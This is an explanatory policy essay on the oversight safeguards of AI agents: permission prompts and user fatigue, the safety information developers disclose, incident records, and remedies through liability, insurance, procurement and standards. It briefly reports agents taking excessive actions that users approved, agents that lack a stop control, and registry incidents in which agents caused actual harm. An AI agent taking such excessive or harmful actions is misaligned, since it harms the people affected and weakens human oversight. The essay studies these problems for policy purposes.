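Users decide how carefully to review the approval requests that developers build into agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 of those surveyed answered questions about agents' permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the agent "kind of defeats the point of being faster" if it needs a click every ten seconds.

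About 62% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. About 82% were more willing to grant a request when the agent ran in an isolated environment. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher.

Letting users write rules in advance does not clearly solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. User-written rules blocked fewer excessive actions than case-by-case approval or review by a model. Users had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide while they were busy, and they then approved most of the excessive actions.

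### What companies disclose

Interviews cannot show how common safeguards are across the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. The sample includes 12 chat products, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 business platforms. All are publicly available, general-purpose products that drew substantial public interest or came from a major developer.

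Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and nine had documented sandboxing. Five disclosed results from internal safety tests, and three had documented third-party testing. The Index has eight safety fields for each agent, 240 in total, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight. The gap matters most for the 13 most autonomous agents, and the AI Agent Index (2025) website reports that only 4 of them had published any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

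A company may have safeguards that it has not documented publicly. For example, a business platform may show its security tests to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The Index is almost a year old, and many of these products have changed since.

Even so, buyers have little information for comparing agents on safety. Capability benchmark results were published for nine of the 30 agents, often without comparable information on safety.

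### Why adoption lags

A company that deploys an agent pays for the safeguards, but other people may suffer most of the harm. Suppose better isolation would cost the invoice company €6,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of leaking every supplier's prices from 5% to 1%. A leak would cost the suppliers €200,000 in total and the company €20,000 in lost goodwill. The isolation would then prevent an expected €8,800 in losses a year, so it would be worth buying overall. But the company would save only €800 of that, so it has a financial reason not to buy the isolation.

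Responsibility for risks is also split between companies, and between teams within a company. HubSpot's Breeze platform lets businesses build agents on OpenAI's models, but HubSpot cannot foresee every use and its customers cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues found that such platforms generally leave customers to switch safeguards on. Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers regarded some risks as belonging to another team or as outside their role. One depended on a tool with a known vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that owned the tool.

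Open-source agents don't even have a seller who could insist on safeguards. Seven of the 30 agents in the Index had an open-source framework, so anyone can download the software around the model, change it and remove the checks. Two of those seven, Alibaba's MobileAgent and n8n, were among four products in the Index that could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Openness also has benefits, since a deployer with the skill and motive can read the code and add a stop control. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that open-source frameworks gave more control over permissions and data than Claude Code did.

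### Liability, insurance, procurement and standards

Liability would shift the cost of harm back to whoever could have prevented it. If the invoice company had to compensate its suppliers in full, the €6,000 isolation would save it an expected €8,800 a year, so the company would buy it. In practice, a supplier has to notice the leak, trace it to the company and win the claim. If that happened after only one leak in three, the expected saving would fall to about €3,500, and the company would again do better to take the risk.

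Liability can discourage good records, since a detailed audit log helps the supplier prove its case. A rule that presumed the company at fault when its logs were missing would remove the incentive to keep poor records. The law would also have to divide responsibility among the model developer, the agent developer and the deployer, or each would blame the others.

Some evidence suggests that legal pressure affects developers' priorities. Eleven of the 35 participants in the IBM study ranked risks partly by the consequences of breaking the law, and Lee and colleagues mention the EU's data protection rules and its AI Act as motives. One developer, however, thought regulation was "not really my concern". This evidence does not establish that the products became safer.

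Insurance could turn a rare, large loss into a yearly premium that falls when a company adds safeguards. To set the premium, an insurer needs to know how often agents cause harm, and nobody has good figures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events involving agents from 2022 to 2026. An agent based on generative AI acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those, or 24%, involved actual harm. An insurer cannot use that 24% as a probability because, as Kumar and colleagues explain, it reflects the mix of records, and research demonstrations and responsibly disclosed flaws rarely involve real damage. The registry also has no count of agents that ran without incident. Mandatory incident reporting would help only if insurers also learned how many agents were in use and what they were doing.

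The evidence is probably strongest for procurement, though it is indirect. Business customers commonly ask software suppliers for security certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects data. Only 5 of the 30 agents in the Index had no documented compliance with such standards, while 10 had no documented AI safety framework. IBM's developers also described pressure from customers. One prioritized the risk of personal data leaks because clients always asked about them, and another said clients in regulated fields wanted a record of every step the agent took.

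Suppliers seem to produce the documents that customers ask for, so customers have to ask for the right ones. HubSpot's Breeze has several certificates and has had an outside security test, but the Index found no published method or results for that test. A buyer could instead require a demonstration that the agent halts within a stated time, a sample of its audit log, and results from tests of the agent, not just the model. Governments and large banks can insist on such evidence. A company that buys one subscription usually has to accept the standard terms, though it benefits if a larger customer has already forced an improvement.

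Standards would make the other remedies easier to apply, because a court, an insurer and a buyer could all refer to the same requirement. They could also reduce the engineering costs that 22 of the 35 developers mentioned, if tool makers built common safeguards once for everyone. But companies could meet a standard without becoming much safer. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt injection tests. The tests all involved an attacker and covered three of the registry's twelve surfaces, which are the parts of a system where something can go wrong. The registry also contains 92 safety failures with no attacker, which a certificate based on InjecAgent alone would not cover.

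All of these measures are hardest to apply to open-source agents. A volunteer who publishes code has no customers to lose and often no money to pay damages, and making volunteers liable could end useful projects. It would be fairer to hold the deployer responsible and make the safe configuration the default, so that a company has to remove the sandbox deliberately. Cloud platforms that host these agents could also require a working stop control, but they can't enforce this for agents that people run on their own computers.
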